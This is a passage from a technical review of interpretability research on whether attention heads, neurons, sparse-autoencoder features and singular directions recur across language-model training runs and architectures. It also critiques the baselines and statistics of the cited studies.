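*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports much smaller effects from removing induction heads. It measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens when the block repeats, then replaces the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages. This eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement, depending on the model. The effect was smallest in two of the larger models, GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%).

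The two sets of results are compatible because accuracy and loss respond differently to the same damage. Suppose induction heads raise the probability of B from 1 in 9,900 to 20%, and removing five of them lowers it to 5%. B may no longer be the top prediction, which would reduce accuracy to zero, but the model still keeps about 82% of the reduction in loss. The tests also differ in that a repeated block gives the model a longer passage to match than a single repeated pair does.

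Redundancy is another likely reason for the small effects. All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' model developed some induction behaviour. The intact model was 99.99% accurate, and removing any single head other than the strongest made almost no difference. Accuracy was still about 98% when only the strongest head was removed, and also when it was the only one of the eight kept. The weaker heads could together replace the strongest one, so removing heads one at a time would have made nearly all of them look useless.

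The connections were redundant too, since the model's three previous-token heads fed the induction heads in a many-to-many arrangement instead of forming separate pairs.

A single second-layer head was enough to learn the task. Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer. Every head learned the task, although more slowly than the full model. The order in which the heads learned it alone also differed from the order in which they developed in the full model. Which head becomes strongest, and how many others join it, therefore depends partly on how the heads interact during training. Another run could easily distribute the task across the heads differently and perform just as well.

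The number of induction heads in a model also depends on the cutoff. Pythia-1B has 3 at Xu's standard threshold, 6 at a threshold of 30 and 11 at a threshold of 10. In OLMo 1B, two very selective heads account for nearly the whole effect. There is good evidence that both models have induction heads, but saying they have the same number would mean little.

Olsson and colleagues removed heads more than 50,000 times to measure how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting better as it reads more of a text. They didn't do this for their full-scale models, because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model. They rate their evidence for those models as weaker.

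| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

These grades concern how important the heads are. Olsson and colleagues have direct evidence that the heads exist in the full-scale models, because they ran the same attention test on models of every size.

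### Six seeds of one small model

Xu also trained six seeds of a model with 51 million parameters, 8 layers and 16 heads per layer. The training text was simple children's stories, with occasional passages that included a secret code, always one of 512 codewords, and later prompted the model for it. All six seeds learned to retrieve the code, but with different heads. One seed used four heads in the first layer, while the other five used heads in the last three layers.

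In the seed that used four first-layer heads, removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other first-layer heads had no effect. Removing the heads in layers 6 and 7 that a second seed relied on also had no effect in this model.

The reverse test gave a different result. In the second seed, removing its own four heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, and removing the heads with the same numbers as the first seed's four lowered it to 25%. A figure caption nevertheless says that removing another seed's heads has no effect. Xu concludes that both seeds use the same four first-layer heads. That would be an unlikely coincidence, because head numbers are arbitrary and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16. The random control heads for the second seed came from layers 6 and 7, so the control does not rule out that removing any four first-layer heads would lower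 accuracy by a similar amount.

These results don't test whether induction heads recur. An ordinary induction head can't form in the first layer, because no earlier head has recorded the preceding token there. A first-layer head could find the code by attending to any of the 512 codewords, without matching the words around it. In the seeds where later layers were used, the heads may have done the same or formed a real induction circuit. In the second case, training the same architecture on the same task produced different mechanisms in different seeds.

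### Do researchers find only what they test for?

One might object that these studies were bound to find the heads they looked for, because one of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M must have the highest previous-token score, whatever the model has learned.

Chance can't explain scores as high as those in trained models. A head that spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens would put 1% on the target, and small random differences among a few hundred such heads would not bring any of them close to the 98% that Crosbie and Shutova measured in Llama-3-8B. Early checkpoints are also a control. They have the same number of heads and are scored on the same test, but their best heads score low until about when the circuit forms.

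Induction and previous-token heads appear in model after model, but this doesn't show that attention heads in general recur. In Pythia-1B, only 11 of the 128 heads pass Xu's standard thresholds for induction or previous-token circuits, so the evidence doesn't cover the other 117. Researchers chose these two kinds because they were easy to recognise, and such heads may also be unusually consistent.

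### Can different mechanisms pass the same test?

A behavioural test can also group heads that work differently. For example, GPT-2's induction heads may match positions instead of tokens. Trott measured only attention and says he did not investigate what the previous-token heads he identified contribute to predictions.

Heads that pass the same test can also do different things in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, all with high prefix-matching scores on random tokens:

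- One copies repeated passages literally. Its prefix-matching score is 0.75 and its copying score is 0.89.
- One attends to the corresponding word in an earlier passage in another language. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20.
- One finds earlier lines that follow the same pattern as the current line, even when the words differ. Its scores are 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying. On a set of similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions.

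All three would count as the same kind of head on an attention score alone. The copying score separates the translation head from the other two, but it can't show that the third head recognises patterns.

Some evidence suggests that the wiring between these heads recurs across models, as well as their behaviour. Xu removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Correct predictions on the induction test fell to zero in the first two models and to 6 out of 2,000 in the third, as expected if induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

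But the comparison with random heads is doubtful. The control results are identical to those of the controls in the induction-head experiment, which removed only three or four heads, mostly from later layers. So they don't measure how much damage removing eight or nine random heads from the previous-token layers would do. Many previous-token heads are in early layers, where removing almost any large group of heads might disrupt the rest of the model.

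None of these experiments compares W_QK and W_OV for corresponding heads in different seeds. There is strong evidence that heads with the same behaviour recur, but much weaker evidence that they compute similar maps. Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds share a vocabulary, so researchers could test this directly. They could compare the token-by-token matching and copying tables of each model's induction heads, at least for the part of the computation that doesn't pass through MLPs.

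### Does next-token prediction make these heads inevitable?

Previous-token and induction heads may also recur because nearly every language model needs them. Text often repeats names and phrases, so a model can predict many tokens better by using attention to copy what followed the last occurrence. Trott chose previous-token heads partly because they are simple and useful for predicting the next token. He presents them as a case where generalisation between models should succeed if it can succeed anywhere.

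This makes the positive result less surprising, but not trivial. The need to copy repeated text explains why some part of the model must do it, but not why a few specialised heads do most of the copying instead of every head doing a little. Nor does it explain why training produces several induction heads when one could be enough, as happened in Singh and colleagues' model. The studies could also have found that some seeds never develop a strong previous-token head, which would have been strong evidence against recurrence.

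Induction heads are a favourable case, so their recurrence across models is a poor guide to whether other heads recur. A head that handles a rare construction lowers the loss only slightly, and another head or an MLP may be able to do the same work. Training would therefore favour such a head much less strongly than it favours induction heads.

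## Do heads in general recur, and does another unit recur better?

Researchers can search any model for previous-token and induction heads because they know what these heads do. They can't search for most other heads this way, so to find out whether those recur, they have to compare all the heads of one training run with those of another. Bali and colleagues did this for 1,210 models.

### Comparing every head across training runs

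The models came in 26 configurations, all similar to GPT-2. Twenty-four were combinations of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. Each was trained 50 times on 2 billion tokens of text. The other two were GPT-2 small with Adam and with AdamW, each trained five times on 9 billion tokens.

In each configuration, Bali and colleagues chose one run as an anchor and applied best-match to each of its heads, using 100 short prompts. A head's stability is its best similarity to any head in the same layer of another run, averaged over the other runs.

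In an 8-layer model with MLPs and 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, average head stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose in the last layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Some layers had both stable and unstable heads, so a layer with an average of 0.70 could include several heads that recur almost exactly.

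A head's counterpart can form in a different layer in another run, but this explains little of the drop in stability. Previous-token heads formed in different layers in some Pythia-14M seeds, and Trott suggests that training may have several "attractors" that a run can settle into. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, however, stability rose only slightly. Most best matches were still in the same layer, although middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

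Bali and colleagues also mapped heads from all the configurations, based on how far apart each head's outputs were for different prompts. Heads at similar relative depths clustered together. They conclude that depth largely determines a head's role. But a head's output also depends on the residual stream vectors it reads, so the clusters could partly reflect how the stream changes with depth.

### What a high score means

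The first layer's score of 1.0 doesn't show that each of its heads has its own counterpart in every run. Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the others in its layer. Heads in early and late layers resembled others in the same layer, while those in the middle layers were the most distinctive. Heads were therefore most distinctive roughly where they were least stable, so the high stability scores in early and late layers may only reflect types of pattern that many heads share.

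Suppose an early head has a stability of 0.97, and its similarity to its closest neighbour in its own model is 0.96. A middle-layer head has a stability of 0.70, but its similarity to its closest neighbour is 0.30. The middle-layer head is much better evidence of recurrence, although its stability is lower. Bali and colleagues do not report a chance baseline, so their scores can't distinguish these two cases.

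The gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16. A head's best match among 16 unrelated candidates will usually be closer than its best match among 8, especially where the candidates differ most from one another. Having more candidates would therefore raise the scores of middle layers in particular.

Longer prompts lowered stability, notably in the middle layers. Part of this drop may come from the arithmetic effect of text length on cosine similarity. That effect is small for heads that attend mainly to the first token, so the size of the drop depends on the kinds of head in each layer.

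### Why weight decay might raise stability

AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 produced clearly higher stability than Adam in all the attention-only models and in 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but made little difference in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, barely changed. For GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so weight decay may not be the only cause of the difference there.

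Weight decay removes some of a head's change-of-basis freedom, but attention patterns don't depend on a head's internal coordinates, so the higher scores must come from changes in the patterns themselves.

The runs may really have converged on more similar heads, but weight decay could also raise the similarity scores by making attention more even. Suppose two heads attend over 20 tokens, and each gives a positive attention score to a different token and zero to the other 19.

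| Score of the favourite token | Attention to the favourite token | Cosine similarity of the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The two heads favour different tokens in every row, yet shrinking their scores makes them look alike.

Idle heads could have the same effect. Without weight decay, a head that writes almost nothing may keep much of its random starting pattern. In the smaller models, AdamW reduced every weight by 0.001% at each step, apart from the gradient update. Training on two billion tokens, in batches of five 1,024-token texts, takes about 390,000 steps, which would shrink a weight with no gradient to 2% of its starting value. Attention scores depend on the product of query and key weights, so they would shrink to about 0.04%, leaving attention almost perfectly even. Idle heads from different runs would then match closely.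 Adam enlarges small gradients, so few weights change through decay alone, but decay still tends to make idle heads more alike.

Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW reduces the size of the heads' outputs, which is consistent with all three explanations. Measuring how evenly the heads attend under each optimiser would help tell the explanations apart.

### Query weights and the effect of removing heads

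Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations, but eight of the 26 have only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or -1. Among the other 18, it ranged from -0.03 to -0.96, and only four were individually significant at the 5% level. The fact that all 18 are negative still suggests a relationship, although stability could follow a similar trend with depth across configurations for reasons unrelated to weight size.

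The size of W_QK would also be a better measure than the size of W_Q, because doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves a head's function unchanged. If heads with large query weights tend to have a large W_QK, they also tend to have sharper attention, and the table above shows why sharper heads would match less well.

Bali and colleagues then set each head's output in the anchor run to zero, measured how much perplexity rose, and correlated this rise with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to be more negative in deeper layers, which they interpret as unstable heads becoming more important with depth. With eight heads in a layer, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.4 in either direction, so the evidence comes from the trend over many layers rather than any single layer.

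This trend may have a less surprising explanation. Heads that attend mostly to the first token look alike in every run and often contribute little, so removing them does less damage than removing a head with a distinctive pattern. In that case, the stability score would be highest for the heads whose recurrence matters least.

### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is much more stable across runs than the heads, but they measured the two differently. For the stream they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates how similar each model's stream vectors for different inputs are to one another, then compares the two models' tables. Rotating either stream therefore doesn't change the score. The head scores are cosine similarities between attention patterns, computed one head at a time. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine similarity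 of 0.7 are on different scales, so the higher CKA doesn't show that the stream is more stable.

CKA can also be high for unrelated data. In its simplest form, it gives a score of about p / (p + n) for two unrelated sets of n random vectors with p independent coordinates, or 0.84 for 100 vectors of 512 coordinates. Bali and colleagues used a nonlinear version, which has a similar baseline. Real stream vectors vary mostly along far fewer than 512 directions, which lowers the baseline by an unknown amount. Bali and colleagues acknowledge that CKA comparisons between seeds can mislead.

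The conclusion may still be right. If two runs divide the same job among their heads differently, the individual heads won't match, but the sum they write to the stream could match. A fairer comparison would apply CKA to each layer's total attention output as well as to the stream.

### Neurons have a privileged basis but rarely recur

Like heads, MLP neurons are well defined because they can't be mixed with one another. If that were enough for a unit to recur, most neurons should have counterparts in other training runs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

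They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons, and subtracted this second average from the first. The second average is a baseline that shows how well a neuron would match if the neuron axes had no special meaning. Because the baseline search also picks the best match from thousands of candidates, subtracting it corrects for much of the inflation that searching causes.

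Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, though they noted that no threshold is principled. By this standard, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. A neuron's best and worst correlations with the other four models differed by only 0.05 on average, so neurons that matched well in one model usually matched well in all four.

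Universal neurons are active on few tokens and usually have a clear meaning. For example, some respond to words starting with a particular letter, and one responds when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. The neurons appeared early, more than 80% remained universal at later checkpoints, and removing them significantly increased the loss.

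These few neurons recur reliably, so the low percentages are unlikely to come from a test that misses every match. A more plausible reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One run might have a neuron that responds to French text and commas, and another might have one that responds to French text and dates. Both runs detect French, and both neurons are well defined, but neither has an exact counterpart in the other run.

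A privileged basis therefore doesn't guarantee recurrence. The figures of 0.70 for heads and 5% for neurons don't show that heads recur better, because 0.70 is an average similarity with no baseline and 5% is the share of neurons above a strict threshold. A fair comparison would require applying the same kind of baseline and threshold to heads.

### Features of the residual stream match better

If runs learn the same concepts but combine them differently in their neurons, separating the concepts should produce better matches between runs. Researchers try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

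Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features each on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and a small Mamba model. Mamba, a state space model, has no attention heads and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token. For every Pythia feature, they found the most strongly correlated feature anywhere in the Mamba model, over 1 million tokens.

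| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders' seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |

Even on a fixed model, retraining the autoencoders gives features that match imperfectly. Changing the model's seed lowers the average similarity by only another 0.05. Changing the architecture lowers it by 0.02 more, although Mamba has twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidate features, which makes a close match more likely. In the same kind of comparison, Pythia's neurons showed almost no similarity to their nearest equivalents in Mamba.

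More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but the closest matches were mostly features that respond to a single token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Both models split text into the same tokens and learned from the same dataset, so single-token features are the most likely to recur. The high average correlation is therefore weaker evidence that more abstract features recur.

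A feature also can't simply replace a head as the unit of comparison, because a feature describes what the residual stream contains at one position, whereas a head moves information between positions. Two models could have the same features and move them with quite different heads.

### Singular directions inside a head

A unit smaller than a head could be well defined without a privileged basis. The singular value decomposition writes a head's value-output map as

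W_OV = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + … + σ_64 u_64 v_64^T

Each term reads one direction v of the stream and writes another direction u, scaled by its singular value σ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. W_QK can be decomposed in the same way. These terms don't depend on the head's internal basis, unlike the 64 terms that come from pairing the rows of W_Q and W_K.

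Ties between singular values are an exception. If σ_1 and σ_2 are equal, rotating v_1 and v_2 within their plane, and u_1 and u_2 by the same angle within theirs, gives an equally valid decomposition. Exact ties are unlikely, but near-ties cause a similar problem. Take a 2-by-2 matrix with 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates its singular directions by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same change would rotate them by only 0.6 degrees. The maps of two retrained heads are never exactly equal, so singular directions with similar singular values could look unrelated even if the heads do nearly the same thing. In such cases, it is better to compare the subspaces that the groups of directions span.

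In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular directions to look for separate functions inside the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. They gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to preserve the model's predictions on a task while switching off as many directions as possible.

| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy (full model) | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
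| Naming the recipient, as in "John gave a drink to" | 9% | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.77 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3% | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.86 |
| Continuing with a larger number | 5% | not reported | 0.33 |

A small share of the directions preserves much of the behaviour on the first two tasks. The exact-match score for the third is too low to support the claim that the remaining directions have little effect.

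Ahmad and colleagues then examined a head in layer 9 that helps with the first task. Its first singular direction responds mainly to the first token of the text. The seventh separates names from actions, with average values of 3.52 and -4.44. The 28th responds to names, often more strongly on first mention. They conclude that the head performs several independent computations.

The head probably responds to several things, but that doesn't make each direction a separate function. The seventh and 28th both respond to names. A direction as far down the list as the 28th may also be nearly tied in strength with its neighbours, which would make it unstable. The decomposition also forces the directions to be perpendicular, whereas a head's functions need not be. Suppose a head has two equally strong functions that read directions 60 degrees apart and write to perpendicular ones. Its singular input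 directions are then the sum and the difference of the two directions it reads, so each mixes both functions equally.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports stronger evidence that the directions are meaningful. In trained Pythia heads, a few singular directions account for most of a head's preference for one token over others. This concentration was much weaker at the start of training and disappeared in a control that randomly reoriented the singular vectors but kept the singular values. A few large singular values therefore can't explain it on their own.

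Singular directions are therefore better candidates for recurrence than query coordinates. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one trained model, so their results can't show whether the directions recur. A direct test would use the embedding and unembedding matrices to convert the directions into lists of token scores, then compare the lists across models trained from different seeds with the same vocabulary.

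Other decompositions don't follow the boundaries between heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes low-rank, sparse parts of attention as an alternative to heads. It notes that researchers identified many named heads by what they do in predefined contexts, which leaves open what those heads do elsewhere. Such a decomposition could capture in one unit a job that several heads share. But if researchers have to train it, the training adds its own randomness, as it did with the sparse autoencoders, and a comparison across seeds would need to measure that randomness separately.

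### The same algorithm in different model families

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish implementation universality, where models have matching components, from algorithmic universality, where they carry out the same steps. Two models could carry out the same steps without having matching components, for instance if one uses two heads for a step that the other does with one.

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared algorithm in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923?" with at least 98% accuracy. Using activation patching, Bhardia and colleagues swapped the two numbers so that the correct answer changed from "Yes" to "No", replaced one head's output with its output on the original question, and measured how far the model's answer moved back towards "Yes". A score of 1 means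 the answer moved all the way back.

| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma2-9b | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, Bhardia and colleagues found one or two heads that seem to write a "greater than" signal to the stream. In Qwen2.5-3b, for example, a head in layer 20 feeds two heads in layer 24. One of these contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No". Adding the signal artificially often reversed the model's answer. In Llama and Gemma, the signal was already in the stream before the strongest head's layer, so Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models distribute the computation more widely.

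The scores in the table support this contrast for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head stands out from its second strongest more clearly than Qwen2.5-7b's does. The wiring between heads is also clearer in some Qwen models than in others. Patching the strongest connection between two heads gave a score of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7b, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3b, 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7b and 0.02 in Qwen3-4b.

The test of when the signal appears is also limited, because Bhardia and colleagues checked only whether "Yes" and "No" questions were separate along the two directions in which the stream vectors vary most. The signal could be present earlier in the Qwen models but lie along a direction in which the vectors vary less.

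Even if the difference between the families is real, model size or tokenization could be the cause. Llama and Gemma are larger than all four Qwen models, and the largest Qwen model has the weakest top head of the four. The token positions where patching had an effect imply that Llama splits a four-digit number into two tokens, while Qwen and Gemma split it into four, so the task is slightly different for Llama. The study included no retrained copies of any model, so it can't show how much the circuit would vary within a family by chance. It does show that models can have near-perfect accuracy on the same questions and still have quite different head scores.

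### Induction without attention heads

Mamba can continue repeated text, although it has no attention heads. Each Mamba layer has a running memory and a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it.

Wang and colleagues traced how a 24-layer Mamba predicts B after a text of the form A B … A. They replaced the information along one path at a time with information from a text that had a different A or B. The memory in layer 17 mattered most. The layer's convolution combined A and B at the token after B, and the result entered the memory, where the model could retrieve it when A appeared again. A transformer stores the record of A at B itself. They call Mamba's one-token delay the off-by-one motif and do not know why it occurs. They conclude that both models use the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge that this judgement is qualitative.

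Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared architectures in a more controlled way in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models on texts such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the model must answer 3 because 3 followed the earlier C. To locate the stored pair, they changed the earlier C (the key) to another token, which made the model fail. They then restored the original vector at one position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the 3 (the value) repaired the answer, the first layer had recorded the key there, as in the induction circuit. If restoring it at the final C (the query) did, the first layer had retrieved the answer by itself.

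| Model | Intact | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The percentages are the probability of the correct answer in the widest models tested. Based is a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute. It uses the same two steps as the transformer, but with a convolution in place of a previous-token head. Mamba does both steps in one layer. Its convolution links the key to the value, and its memory performs the retrieval. Without the convolution, Mamba failed the task.

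Arora and colleagues also devised a harder task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. Mamba did learn this task without its convolutions, using two layers as a transformer does. The mechanism therefore depends on both the task and the available components.

A related retrieval method appears in both transformers and state space models. According to *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), some heads gather a segment of text, such as one answer to a multiple-choice question, into a single token, and later heads retrieve the relevant summary. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) gives the example of a price list, where the line break after "scallops:50" comes to hold both the item and its number. State space models use a smoother, less clearly divided version of this method.

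*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba recognises repeated patterns, but that induction emerges only at longer contexts than in transformers. The paper measures how similar Mamba's memory is at matching positions, which is less direct than testing whether the model predicts the next token correctly.

Induction heads can be scarce even in models that have attention. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a separate component for copying. In tests on repeated strings of random tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but copied better. Induction heads thus recur in ordinary transformers partly because those models lack a component better suited to copying.

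### The case for the head and the case against it

Every transformer has heads by design, and the softmax keeps them distinct. Researchers can remove a head or record its attention pattern without first training another model to find it, as they must for sparse-autoencoder features. Some kinds of head also recur across many models, while most neurons lack close counterparts and researchers have yet to show that singular directions recur.

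Whether an algorithm recurs across architectures depends on how abstractly one describes it. Wang and colleagues say that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm because both store a pair of tokens and retrieve it later. Arora and colleagues emphasise that Mamba does this in one layer instead of two. Their experiments largely agree, but their descriptions differ in level of detail. A loose enough description would make almost any two successful models count as the same. This is less of a problem for heads because researchers can compare their attention patterns and weights directly.

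The main argument against the head as the recurring unit is that designers choose the number and size of heads before training, and nothing guarantees that functions will fit them. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, whether its function needs fewer or more. One head may therefore perform several small functions, and a large function may be spread over several heads. Another training run could group the same functions differently, and comparing heads one by one would miss what the runs have in common. Bali and colleagues' low scores in the middle layers are consistent with this, but heads with different functions would also produce low scores.

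If training runs learn the same jobs but divide them differently among heads, a layer's total attention output should match much better across seeds than its individual heads do, after correcting both comparisons for chance. If the jobs themselves differ, the total outputs should also match poorly.
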